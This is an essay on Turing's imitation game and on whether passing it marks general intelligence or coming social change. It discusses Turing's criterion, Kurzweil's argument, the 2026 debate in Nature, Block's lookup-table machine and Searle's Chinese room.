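# Passing the Turing test as a milestone: what it shows, what followed, and whether existing computers were already enough

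## What Turing proposed and what counts as passing

In the Turing test, or imitation game, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person using only text. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He proposed it as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Gonçalves recounts in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) how it became the most widely recognised criterion for machine intelligence. Many people came to treat passing it as a milestone, the point at which machines would match human intelligence and society would begin to change as a result. Since 2023, researchers have run controlled versions of the test on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether a machine has passed depends a good deal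 on which version is used and what result counts as passing, and Turing left both more open than many of his readers suppose.

### The imitation game

Turing first described the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is which. They answer questions in typescript, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he may claim that it is shingled and nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy. But even insisting that she is the woman doesn't help much, because the man can type the same thing.

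Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. The other player, B, was a woman in the original game but a man when Turing restated the question some pages later. Most later accounts drop the man-woman game and start with a person and a machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* does. The hidden parties, human or machine, are called witnesses, a word Turing also used.

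Turing limited the conversation to text to separate intellectual from physical capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, and he did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Witnesses may brag about their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration.

Within that channel almost any subject is allowed. Turing gave four specimen questions. Asked to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines and claims never to have been able to write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness takes half a minute and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Asked "Do you play chess?", the witness says yes. Given a chess problem with a king and a rook against a bare king, the witness finds the mating move after 15 seconds. Apart from the chess, the answers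 are unimpressive, but a person might plausibly type them, slowness and error included. Turing said later in the article that a well-programmed machine would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

Turing compared the game to a viva voce, the oral examination a teacher uses to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In a more demanding sample dialogue, the interrogator asks why Shakespeare's line has a summer's day and not a spring day, then whether a winter's day would do, then whether Mr Pickwick would find it so unflattering to be compared to Christmas, which is a winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer. The rules permit small talk, but Turing had in mind questioning that could be sustained and probing, which matters when judging a trial that consists of a few casual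 messages.

Turing admitted that the test could fail a machine that thinks. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise think quite differently from a man and imitate one badly. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Proudfoot (2024) concludes in *The Turing Test*, an encyclopedia article, that Turing considered success sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and therefore not a definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on principle to lie, which would fail when asked "Are you a machine?", however intelligent it was.

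### The criterion and the prediction

By Turing's criterion, the machine does as well as a person if it misleads the interrogator in at least as large a share of games as the man does. The criterion sets no fixed percentage, because the man's success rate depends on who plays.

Eight pages later, Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers with a certain storage capacity would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. In the same notation, *c* would be at least 0.30. A machine can fulfil this forecast without meeting the criterion, or meet the criterion without fulfilling the forecast. If men misled interrogators in 40% of games, a machine that did so in 30% would fulfil the forecast but not meet the criterion. If men did so in only 20%, a machine that managed 25% would meet the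 criterion but not fulfil the forecast.

Turing's wording suggests that he meant the 70% figure only as a forecast. He introduced it as one of his own beliefs, alongside the belief that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and he went on to defend the use of conjectures in science. According to Proudfoot, in 1952 he expected a machine to need at least 100 years to pass his unrestricted test. He may have become more pessimistic between 1950 and 1952, but the two dates are also consistent if the earlier forecast described an intermediate stage and the later one described passing the unrestricted test.

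Even so, the forecast has long been treated as a pass mark. Bawagan (2021), in the magazine *Physics World*, called fooling 30% of judges "the benchmark". *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) calls the same figure "Turing's criterion", but expresses doubt about whether it is the right one. By contrast, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) says that Turing gave no strict threshold and that the commonly cited marks of about 67 to 70% correct identification come from later interpreters. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that the five minutes and the 70% belong to a separate prediction, not to the criterion.

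Turing also did not say how long a game should last or how many games a machine must play, so anyone who runs the test has to decide what counts as passing. Gonçalves thinks Turing left these details out because he never meant anyone to hold the test. On this reading, the game was a thought experiment, partly in jest, that teased critics who were sure of human superiority, and Turing kept varying the players because the details did not matter. The logician Robin Gandy, quoted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), remembered Turing reading passages of the article aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. But Turing also wrote that the conditions of the game would be easy to satisfy, using a number of interrogators and statistics on how often they were right, and that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would be to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment.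 This suggests that he could at least picture a real trial.

### The versions in use

The three-party test is the closest to the 1950 game. The interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side and decides which is the human. The machine is usually scored by its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it. Guessing would give 50%, and so would a flawless imitation. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports that the researchers Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. The same paper argues that a machine should never do better than 50%. That seems right as far as imitation goes, because interrogators who pick the machine much more often than the person can tell the two apart but are mistaken about which is which.

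In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. Turing used this format too. His viva voce has no second witness, and in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 with Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, he described a jury whose members each question a single hidden player (IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* gives an account). In *Human or Not?* (2023), an online game with more than 1.5 million users in its first month, players also chatted briefly with one partner and then voted.

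A pass mark is harder to set for the two-party test, because interrogators sometimes mistake real people for machines, and do so more often as they come to expect good machines. One mark, from *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, is that interrogators judge the machine human as often as they judge human witnesses human, which is close in spirit to Turing's criterion. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) starts from a stricter rule, that no judge identifies the machine, but allows that this may be too strict and that deceiving 90% of judges might be enough. People would probably fail the stricter rule themselves. Turing also noticed, as Proudfoot reports, that jurors in a two-party test might answer "machine" every time without thinking, for fear of the embarrassment of being fooled. They cannot do this in a three-party test, because one of the two witnesses has to be the human.

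Some designs also let the interrogator abstain. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish study, judges could answer "undecided". The score is effectively the average of their verdicts, with a right verdict counted as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0. Chance-level identification gives a score of zero.

Any criterion of the form "no different from a person" or "no different from chance" can be met simply because a small or careless experiment failed to detect a real difference. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) addressed this weakness by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a control. The language model could pass only if interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine under the same conditions. This check shows that the interrogators can detect some machines, but ELIZA is very easy to detect, and an experiment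 that exposes it may still miss subtler signs of a machine.

The last version is the long adversarial test, in which informed judges spend hours trying hard to expose the machine. Turing's 1950 article doesn't describe such a test, but people who doubt that a short chat can show much tend to have something like it in mind.

### What makes the test easier or harder

The most obvious setting is the length of the conversation. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticises *Human or Not?* for its two-minute conversations, in which each participant sent four or five messages, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a cunning but unintelligent program might fool almost everyone in five minutes. But extra time helps only if interrogators use it. In a preliminary study by Wellyanto and colleagues, interrogators had twenty minutes to recognise a particular acquaintance but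 consistently decided within ten.

The test's difficulty also depends on what the judges know. Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator, and in 1952 he said that the judge should not be an expert on machines, which makes the machine's task easier. But his interrogators know that one witness is a machine, which makes them much harder to fool than people who suspect nothing, so a chatbot that deceives strangers on a dating site has not passed a Turing test.

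In Turing's game, the human witness is supposed to help the interrogator, so a bored volunteer who types one-word answers helps the machine instead. Wellyanto and colleagues gave every player an incentive by paying ten dollars a round, which the interrogator and the genuine witness split after a right guess and the impersonator received after a wrong one. They also had people impersonate the same person the machine imitated. This restored a part of Turing's 1950 design that most trials leave out, a human deceiver to compare the machine with.

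The human comparison group may be the least noticed of these settings. Proudfoot points out that varying the age or linguistic ability of the human player can make the machine's task easier or harder. Clumsy or ignorant answers count less against a machine when the human player is a child or an adult writing in a second language. Experimenters can also give a language model a persona prompt, which is a set of written instructions about the human character and style to adopt. A result therefore applies to the combination of model, prompt, judges and human players, not to the model alone.

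### Five claims in one word

Calling the test a "milestone" implies a belief about what comes after it, and stating that belief requires two terms. Strong AI here means a machine with human-level general intelligence, able to do the full range of things people do with their minds. (The philosopher John Searle used the term differently, for the view that a suitable program really has a mind. On his view, a machine could match people at every intellectual task and still understand nothing.) Transformative change means change in the economy and society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A profitable new industry or a new habit of talking to computers falls well short of that.

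People who call the test a milestone may then mean any of five things:

- Passing shows that the machine has general intelligence.
- Passing heralds transformative change.
- Passing causes transformative change.
- A given computer could run a program that passes.
- A given computer could have been used to create such a program.

None of these follows from another without further argument. The claim about general intelligence is an inference from conversation to everything else a mind can do, and it fails if a machine can imitate a person in conversation without having all those other abilities. Even then, passing could herald transformation if the techniques behind it soon led to machines that change the economy, just as a falling barometer heralds a storm without causing it. Passing would be a cause only if the change came from the indistinguishability itself, for instance because machines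 could now take the place of people wherever people deal with one another in writing. And strong AI might exist for years before it transformed anything, if it were very expensive or few people were willing to use it.

"This computer could have passed the Turing test" can mean that the computer could have run a program that passes, or that it could also have been used to create one. Turing asked only whether some imaginable digital computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, would do well in the test. He thought the main difficulty was writing the program and that engineering would probably keep up. For a language model, running the model is called inference, and creating it by fixing the many numbers that determine its output is called training. A computer might be fast enough to run a model in a typed conversation but far too slow to have trained it in a reasonable time.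 Even if a computer was fast enough for both, people would still have needed to know what model to train and how.

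## The view that passing marks human-level intelligence and large change to come

People who believe that passing the Turing test shows general intelligence usually also believe that transformative change will follow. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* says that for decades people thought passing was nearly impossible and would be a strong sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common name for strong AI. Turing supplied most of the argument about intelligence, while later writers, above all the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, contributed more to the argument about society.

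### Why conversation might be enough

Turing's argument starts from the breadth of conversation. He wrote that questions and answers can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". A machine with a single skill will fail such questioning, because its builders don't know in advance what the interrogator will ask. The surest way to prepare a machine for questions about everything is to give it the abilities that the questions call for.

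Even an hour of questioning covers only a few subjects, though, and the interrogator has to infer the rest. This works well with people, since someone who can explain why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day can probably also plan a journey or follow an argument about money. But according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, one skill often predicts similar skills in humans and does not in today's AI systems, which may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. If so, an interrogator learns much less about a machine than about a person from a short chat, and Turing's argument depends on the interrogator asking about a wide range of subjects.

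Turing also appealed to the way people judge one another. Geoffrey Jefferson had declared in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to its limit, this view means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, each of us could be sure only of our own thoughts. He observed that instead of arguing about this forever, we normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He acknowledged some mystery about consciousness but doubted that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

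This reply puts the burden of proof on the doubter, but it doesn't prove that a machine that passes is thinking. If a few letters are enough to convince you that a pen-friend you have never met has a mind, you need a reason to reject the same evidence from a machine. There may be good reasons, such as something you know about how the machine works, and most of the critics discussed below try to give one.

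Turing's argument requires only that passing be sufficient for thinking, not necessary. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, defends the sufficiency claim for a fairly strict test, in which judges do no better than a coin flip after questioning the players for an hour. Apart from arguments that would make a science of the mind impossible, he knows of only one objection, which is based on an imagined program that merely looks up stored replies, and he rejects it. He is not trying to rescue the test, which he thinks has other problems. He also quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who read Turing as claiming only that machines that do well in the actual world will be thinking, not that this holds in every conceivable world. On that reading, the claim is partly empirical, and the behaviour of real machines that pass can count for or against it.

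Turing's conclusion was about thinking, and "human-level general intelligence" is a later interpretation. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in the 1950 article after the title. He doubts that Turing would have applied the idea of generality to intelligence as he did to computation. Still, the interpretation is plausible, because a machine that could converse competently on any subject would have a good claim to general intelligence, and Turing ended the article hoping that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

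### From passing to a changed world

Kurzweil adopted the idea that written language can express the whole range of human thought. A competent judge can ask about common knowledge, the news, the witness's life story and how things feel, and can switch between them without warning. Kurzweil concluded that a machine needs the full range of human intelligence to keep up. His argument is about a demanding test, like the one in his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, specifies that a committee with representatives of both men will choose three judges and three human players for that test.

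Kurzweil expected a machine that passed the test to surpass people soon after matching them, because computers already have advantages over brains. Electronic circuits work much faster than neurons, and computers can store huge amounts of information and recall it exactly. An engineer can also copy a trained program onto another computer in minutes, while a person has to spend years learning French even if a friend already speaks it. Computers lacked the human side of intelligence, such as understanding language and dealing with unfamiliar situations. A machine that gained these abilities would keep its existing advantages and so be ahead of people overall.

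The whole argument from the test to a changed society then runs like this:

1. A machine passes a demanding Turing test.
2. It therefore has the full range of human intellectual abilities.
3. Because it is a program, people can run it faster, give it more memory and make copies, so machines soon surpass people at intellectual work.
4. Society and the economy change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

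Turing's argument is meant to show that a machine that passes the test has human abilities, and Kurzweil's points about speed, memory and copying are meant to show that such a machine can go on to have superior ones. But superior intellectual ability doesn't transform anything by itself, so the argument for large change must also assume that people can run the machines cheaply and in large numbers, and will let them do a large share of the work that matters.

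Suppose a machine as good as an able engineer costs $1,000 an hour to run. Its owner can copy the program freely, but each working copy needs its own hardware, so firms will keep hiring engineers. If it cost $1 an hour to run, they might stop. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person can do ten years' reasoning in one year, but it can't make concrete set or a drug trial finish ten times sooner. Laws and habits may also keep machines out of jobs they could do well.

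On the problem of cost, Kurzweil argues that the price of computing has fallen exponentially for a long time, and he expects this to continue. One can also argue that machines would help make the premise true, since designing better chips and programs is intellectual work. This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on how much a shortage of thinking delays the research, compared with slow experiments or scarce hardware. Neither argument establishes whether people will want to hand over the work.

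Kurzweil did not expect everyone to notice the milestone at once. *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, includes a mock news report in which computer scientists around the world celebrate and Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, admits he was wrong. Kurzweil then said that the real event would almost certainly not be covered that way. So a lukewarm or disputed reception is not evidence against his view.

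### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four academics work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, which Daily Nous readers quote as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and rely on clear cases instead. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

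Johnson, in an article for the university where the four did the work, explains that they look for both breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within each domain, as opposed to superficial engagement with it. They then sort the evidence into three levels:

| Level | What it takes |
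|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries |

They say the leading language models had reached the first two levels. They don't require the superhuman level, because hardly any human reaches it either.

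In this scheme, passing the Turing test is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. Like Turing, Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads. But they hold that no single test is definitive, and they rely mostly on expert performance. A reader could therefore accept their conclusion and still think that Turing trusted conversation too much.

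They also list four things general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universal, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It need not work the way human intelligence does, because the brain may be only one way of producing intelligence. It also need not be superintelligence, meaning ability beyond that of any human.

Most of these exclusions are hard to dispute individually, but the argument relies heavily on them as a group. One reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, thought the standard too lenient. The paper excuses a model from matching the best physicists and number theorists because no person masters both subjects, yet no person has a model's memory, data or energy supply. The reader likened this to firing a projectile from a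 cannon, noting how fast it goes compared with a bird, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The paper answers a similar complaint, about the amount of data models need, by arguing that a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays just as well as one who took a year. This seems right if the question is what a system can do now, but it is less convincing if intelligence includes the ability to learn something new from a handful of examples, as children do.

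Philosophers disagreed about the comment. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote on Leiter Reports that he thought its conclusion had been true for more than two years, and Martin Peterson wrote on Daily Nous that he found the article "pretty good and convincing". Most of the longer replies on the two sites were critical.

### Goals, bodies and mistakes

Chen and colleagues consider the objection that language models have no goals of their own and act only when someone gives them a task. They accept this description but argue that a system can be intelligent without starting anything. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Will Conner, who describes himself as a novice on the subject, objected on Daily Nous that *general* intelligence plausibly requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new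 situations, and adapt as it pursues them, and that an oracle might do none of these things.

Whether the oracle is a good example depends on what counts as a cognitive task. It is if the tasks are questions with answers, but not if they include running a project for several months, during which the original plan stops making sense, because that requires forming and revising goals, which the oracle can't do. The informal definition is unclear about which tasks count, and conversation in a Turing test mostly tests the ability to answer questions.

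The authors also think that critics who say intelligence requires a body are biased towards humans. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story found this puzzling, because the authors' own definition uses human tasks as the standard, and some of these involve moving about and handling things. Conner added that the better argument for embodiment does not require a human body, only feedback from an environment to which the system can adapt, and Hawking plainly had that.

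Turing's test supports this view, since he deliberately left physical skills out of it, and it is natural to read "cognitive" as leaving them out too. But even if a machine doesn't need a body to be intelligent, it may need one to be transformative. A disembodied machine could not build houses or nurse the sick without robots or human helpers, which limits how much of the economy it could change.

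Models tend to state falsehoods confidently, which people call hallucination. The authors reply that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases and often assert them with confidence. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that models make mistakes of a completely different kind. Another commenter suggested that this might matter because a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, and her errors will roughly match the warning, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

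Some experimental evidence supports a difference of this kind. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even when the input itself flagged the uncertainty. The comment they were replying to is consistent with these results, because it doesn't require machines to work as humans do. The finding still weakens the inference from good conversation to good judgement elsewhere, because people who rely on someone's advice count on her to hesitate when she doesn't know enough.

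### Whether behaviour can settle it

Other critics reject the comparison with people altogether. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the comparison treats humans and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs, when only the human mind is one. Engineers built the models and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by statistical optimisation. Vannacci argues that this mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. Establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

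This standard is too strict. Any machine's behaviour can be explained by its mechanism, and a complete neuroscience would presumably explain human behaviour in terms of neurons without showing that people don't think. It is also doubtful that anyone has such an explanation for language models. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says in Johnson's article that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The fact that engineers trained a model to predict text does not explain how it solves a given problem.

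Tim Maudlin makes a more careful case on Daily Nous. In a grocery store, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If you learn that many people have been making convincing imitation fruit, a glance is no longer enough, even though the apple looks the same. Similarly, when a person talks sensibly, we also know that she has a human brain and learned things as humans do. We know that neither is true of a language model, and Maudlin thinks ignoring this would be a mistake rather than a way to avoid bias.

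That is a good answer to Turing's point about the polite convention because it gives a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Maudlin's. A shopper who suspects imitation fruit can cut it open, but can also smell it or bite into it. Similarly, someone who distrusts a model's conversation can test the model on unfamiliar problems. Maudlin's claim that no output alone would ever convince him relies on the imaginary lookup table, not on the fruit.

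Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's claim to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. The comment may well reflect sympathy for functionalism, but its argument doesn't depend on it. Behavior can be evidence of intelligence even if intelligence is more than behavior, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection even though an infection is more than a fever.

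Part of the dispute is about what "AGI" and "human-level intelligence" mean. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that the *Nature* comment lowers this standard to good results on tests. The comment would presumably count expert work in many fields as broad enough. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, doubts that there is one answer to whether machines have reached human-level intelligence, since it is a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and a machine can have some without others. The post also notes that "AGI" is associated with superintelligence and with the singularity, Kurzweil's name for the upheaval he expects. The comment denies that AGI requires superintelligence, but a reader who hears that AGI has arrived may still conclude that the upheaval has begun.

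Quattrociocchi and colleagues also reason from the economy back to intelligence. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that automation by AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and they find such modest effects hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Like Kurzweil's argument, this inference needs the extra premise that general intelligence quickly shows up in the economy. The comment rejects that premise, because it treats speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of intelligence, not part of it. If that is right, slow growth doesn't prove that the machines lack intelligence, and fast growth need not follow soon after intelligence arrives.

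### What the view predicts

If passing a demanding test shows general intelligence, machines that pass should be good at nearly all the intellectual work that people do, including work that no interrogator asked about. Occasional mistakes would not refute this, but large gaps would, such as a machine that talked like an educated adult but could not learn an ordinary office job or keep a project on course for a week. The machines should also still pass when expert judges can question them for hours. If a machine passes for five minutes but fails under longer questioning, Kurzweil can fairly say that the short test was never the milestone he meant.

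The view's prediction about society is harder to test, because "soon" can mean almost anything. Kurzweil's dates help a little, since he expected a machine to pass by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045, sixteen years later. A year or two without an industrial revolution would therefore not count against him, but several decades would. Some signs should appear much earlier. Machines should overtake experts at intellectual work not long after passing, the cost of using them should fall, and firms should begin to give them whole jobs, including AI research. If machines became cheap and better than experts but the economy hardly changed, the view would be wrong about how widely people would use them, though passing might still be a good sign of intelligence. If great changes came from systems that nobody could mistake for a person, such as programs that design drugs or control factories,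 Kurzweil would be right about the transformation but wrong to expect the Turing test to signal it.

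## The view that passing shows little about intelligence

Many philosophers and computer scientists doubt that passing the Turing test would show much about a machine's intelligence. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes without thinking, and John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, however well it converses. Others object on more practical grounds that interrogators are too easy to fool, or that the test checks whether a machine resembles a person, not whether it is intelligent.

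### A machine that looks up its replies

Block, an American philosopher, described his machine in 1981, and McDermott quotes the description at length to attack it. Suppose a test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers write and store every conversation in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary, sensible person. When the interrogator types a first message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is over.

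In a simpler version, the programmers choose one reply to each thing the interrogator might type at each point, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The result is a lookup table with one stored reply for every possible conversation so far. If the interrogator says it is sunny today, the stored reply might be that the forecast was for rain. If he then admits he was lying, the table has another entry with a reply to that.

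Block thought that this machine would pass and that it had "the intelligence of a toaster". It only matches strings of characters, and the people who wrote the entries did all the thinking before the conversation began. He compared the machine to a two-way radio, which produces sensible remarks because a sensible person is at the other end. The comparison is not exact, because the person on the radio hears the question, while Block's programmers must answer every possible question in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it, not on the behaviour alone.

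The machine can work only if the test has a fixed time limit, because otherwise no finite table would be enough. The judges must not compare notes, because the tidier version would give two of them identical answers to identical questions. The programmers also have to store typing times with the replies, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. And a table that took years to write would contain nothing about this morning's news.

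### How big the table would be

Suppose the interrogator can use only the 26 letters and the space, and that each message is 100 characters long, or roughly twenty words. Each character has 27 possibilities, so there are 27<sup>100</sup> possible messages, or about 10<sup>143</sup>. The table needs an entry for each of them to give its first reply, which is far more entries than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

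Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, but the table would still be far too large to build without them. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character only doubles the number of plausible texts. That leaves 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities for the first message, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. But the table has to cover every combination of messages, so after four of them it needs 2<sup>400</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>120</sup>, which is about 10<sup>40</sup> for every atom in the universe. The machine's replies don't add to the total, because the interrogator's messages determine them.

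McDermott's estimate is for a more realistic test. He lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly words from the 10,000 most common, with a few invented names and some punctuation. That still allows about 10<sup>367</sup> different messages in a single turn. For an hour-long interview with fifty exchanges, the number of entries would have more than 17,000 digits.

Block knew that his machine was absurdly large. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head, and that creatures the size of electrons might do the recording. He could use such a fanciful example because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly to anything, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. His example doesn't refute the more modest claim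 that Copeland and Proudfoot attribute to Turing, which is that machines that do well in the test in the actual world will be thinking.

### What a smaller program has to do

The lookup table grows exponentially, because each further message multiplies the number of entries. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) applies it to the Turing test. Aaronson first argues that a finite table could pass any test of limited length, so computers can pass such a test in principle. Opponents of machine intelligence therefore have to claim that every program that passes would need astronomical resources, much as the table does. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of a proof in the foreseeable future.

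Aaronson also sets out a reply that other writers have made to Searle, and it works equally well against Block. The giant table may understand nothing, but it could not fit into the observable universe. If a compact, efficient program passes, we have to explain how it manages with so little storage. The natural explanation is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, as we would expect of a mind. Aaronson finds this reply "extremely interesting" but declines to endorse it. It seems to imply that two programs could give exactly the same answers but only one would be conscious or intelligent, because it was small.

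This implication is less strange if we treat the program's size only as a clue to how it works. A pupil who can multiply any two six-digit numbers must be using a method, because there are about 800 billion answers, too many to memorise. Similarly, a program small enough to exist can't store a reply to every possible conversation, so it must work out at least some of its replies from something more general.

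But a machine can have a method without being intelligent, as a pocket calculator does for multiplying. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, is tiny and has no table of whole conversations. It mostly rephrases the user's own words and returns them. The argument from size is therefore convincing only when the questioning is long and varied enough that such simple methods would fail. Language models, some of which run on a laptop, are certainly not looking up whole conversations. They may still rely on memorised fragments of text more than an interrogator realises, especially if he asks common questions.

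### Whether the table itself could be a mind

McDermott goes further and argues that even the full table might be intelligent. He first objects to Block's suggestion that programmers might shrink the table with various tricks. For example, if the interrogator gives his name and asks the machine to remember it, a pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program that can store a name needs only one. But this barely reduces the table's size. To shrink it enough, programmers would also have to deal with grammar, meaning and changes of topic. That would be serious AI research, and it would no longer be obvious that the resulting program was unintelligent.

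He then asks where the table came from. If a vast team of actors wrote the replies, McDermott agrees that the machine should not count, because the interrogator is really talking to the actors with a delay. But the table could have a different origin. Suppose there is a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a message, uses what it knows to work out a reply, updates its knowledge and waits for the next message. Programmers often speed up software by having some of its work done in advance, and with unlimited storage they could have all of it done:

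1. List every message the interrogator might type first, and give each one its own branch of the program.
2. In each branch the message is now known, so work out the reply and the updated knowledge, and store them.
3. Do the same for every possible second message, then every third, until the hour is used up.

This leaves a huge list of instructions of the form "if the interrogator has typed this, print that", which is Block's table. The original program recorded in one place that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. The table has no such record, but the name appears in every reply where it should. None of the steps changes what the program would say, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which its intelligence could disappear. He thinks people deny that the table is intelligent because they picture someone looking up square roots without knowing what a square root is. In his view, that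 person corresponds to the small lookup routine, and we should consider the whole table instead.

I don't think this argument fully succeeds. The lack of a sharp dividing line doesn't make the two ends alike, just as a man can go bald although no single hair makes the difference. The second step is also a problem, because it involves running the model of Aunt Bertha on every possible message. If any thinking takes place, it takes place then, as it did in the actors' heads in the version McDermott ruled out. The finished table might only be a recording of that thinking.

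Even so, somebody or something had to work out the replies, unless the table came into existence by chance, which is conceivable but very unlikely. So Block is right that passing does not logically prove that the machine is intelligent. It may still be strong evidence, just as footprints on a beach are strong evidence that someone walked there, even though a sculptor could have made them. How strong it is depends on the questioning. Passing after five minutes of small talk is weak evidence, because small talk is so predictable that a modest stock of prepared answers can cover much of it.

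Block's remark that the intelligence belongs to the programmers can also be adapted to language models. Perhaps they only pass on the intelligence of the people whose writing they learned from. McDermott rejects the general idea because a game-playing program can find a forced win that its programmer could never have seen, so the discovery was not the programmer's. The same argument can be made for a language model, but only where it produces something that its sources did not contain.

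### The Chinese room

Searle's argument, published in 1980, is about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to write in response to the ones he receives, and he passes the results back out. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. He concluded that running the right program is not enough to give anything a mind, and therefore that the view he called "strong AI" is false.

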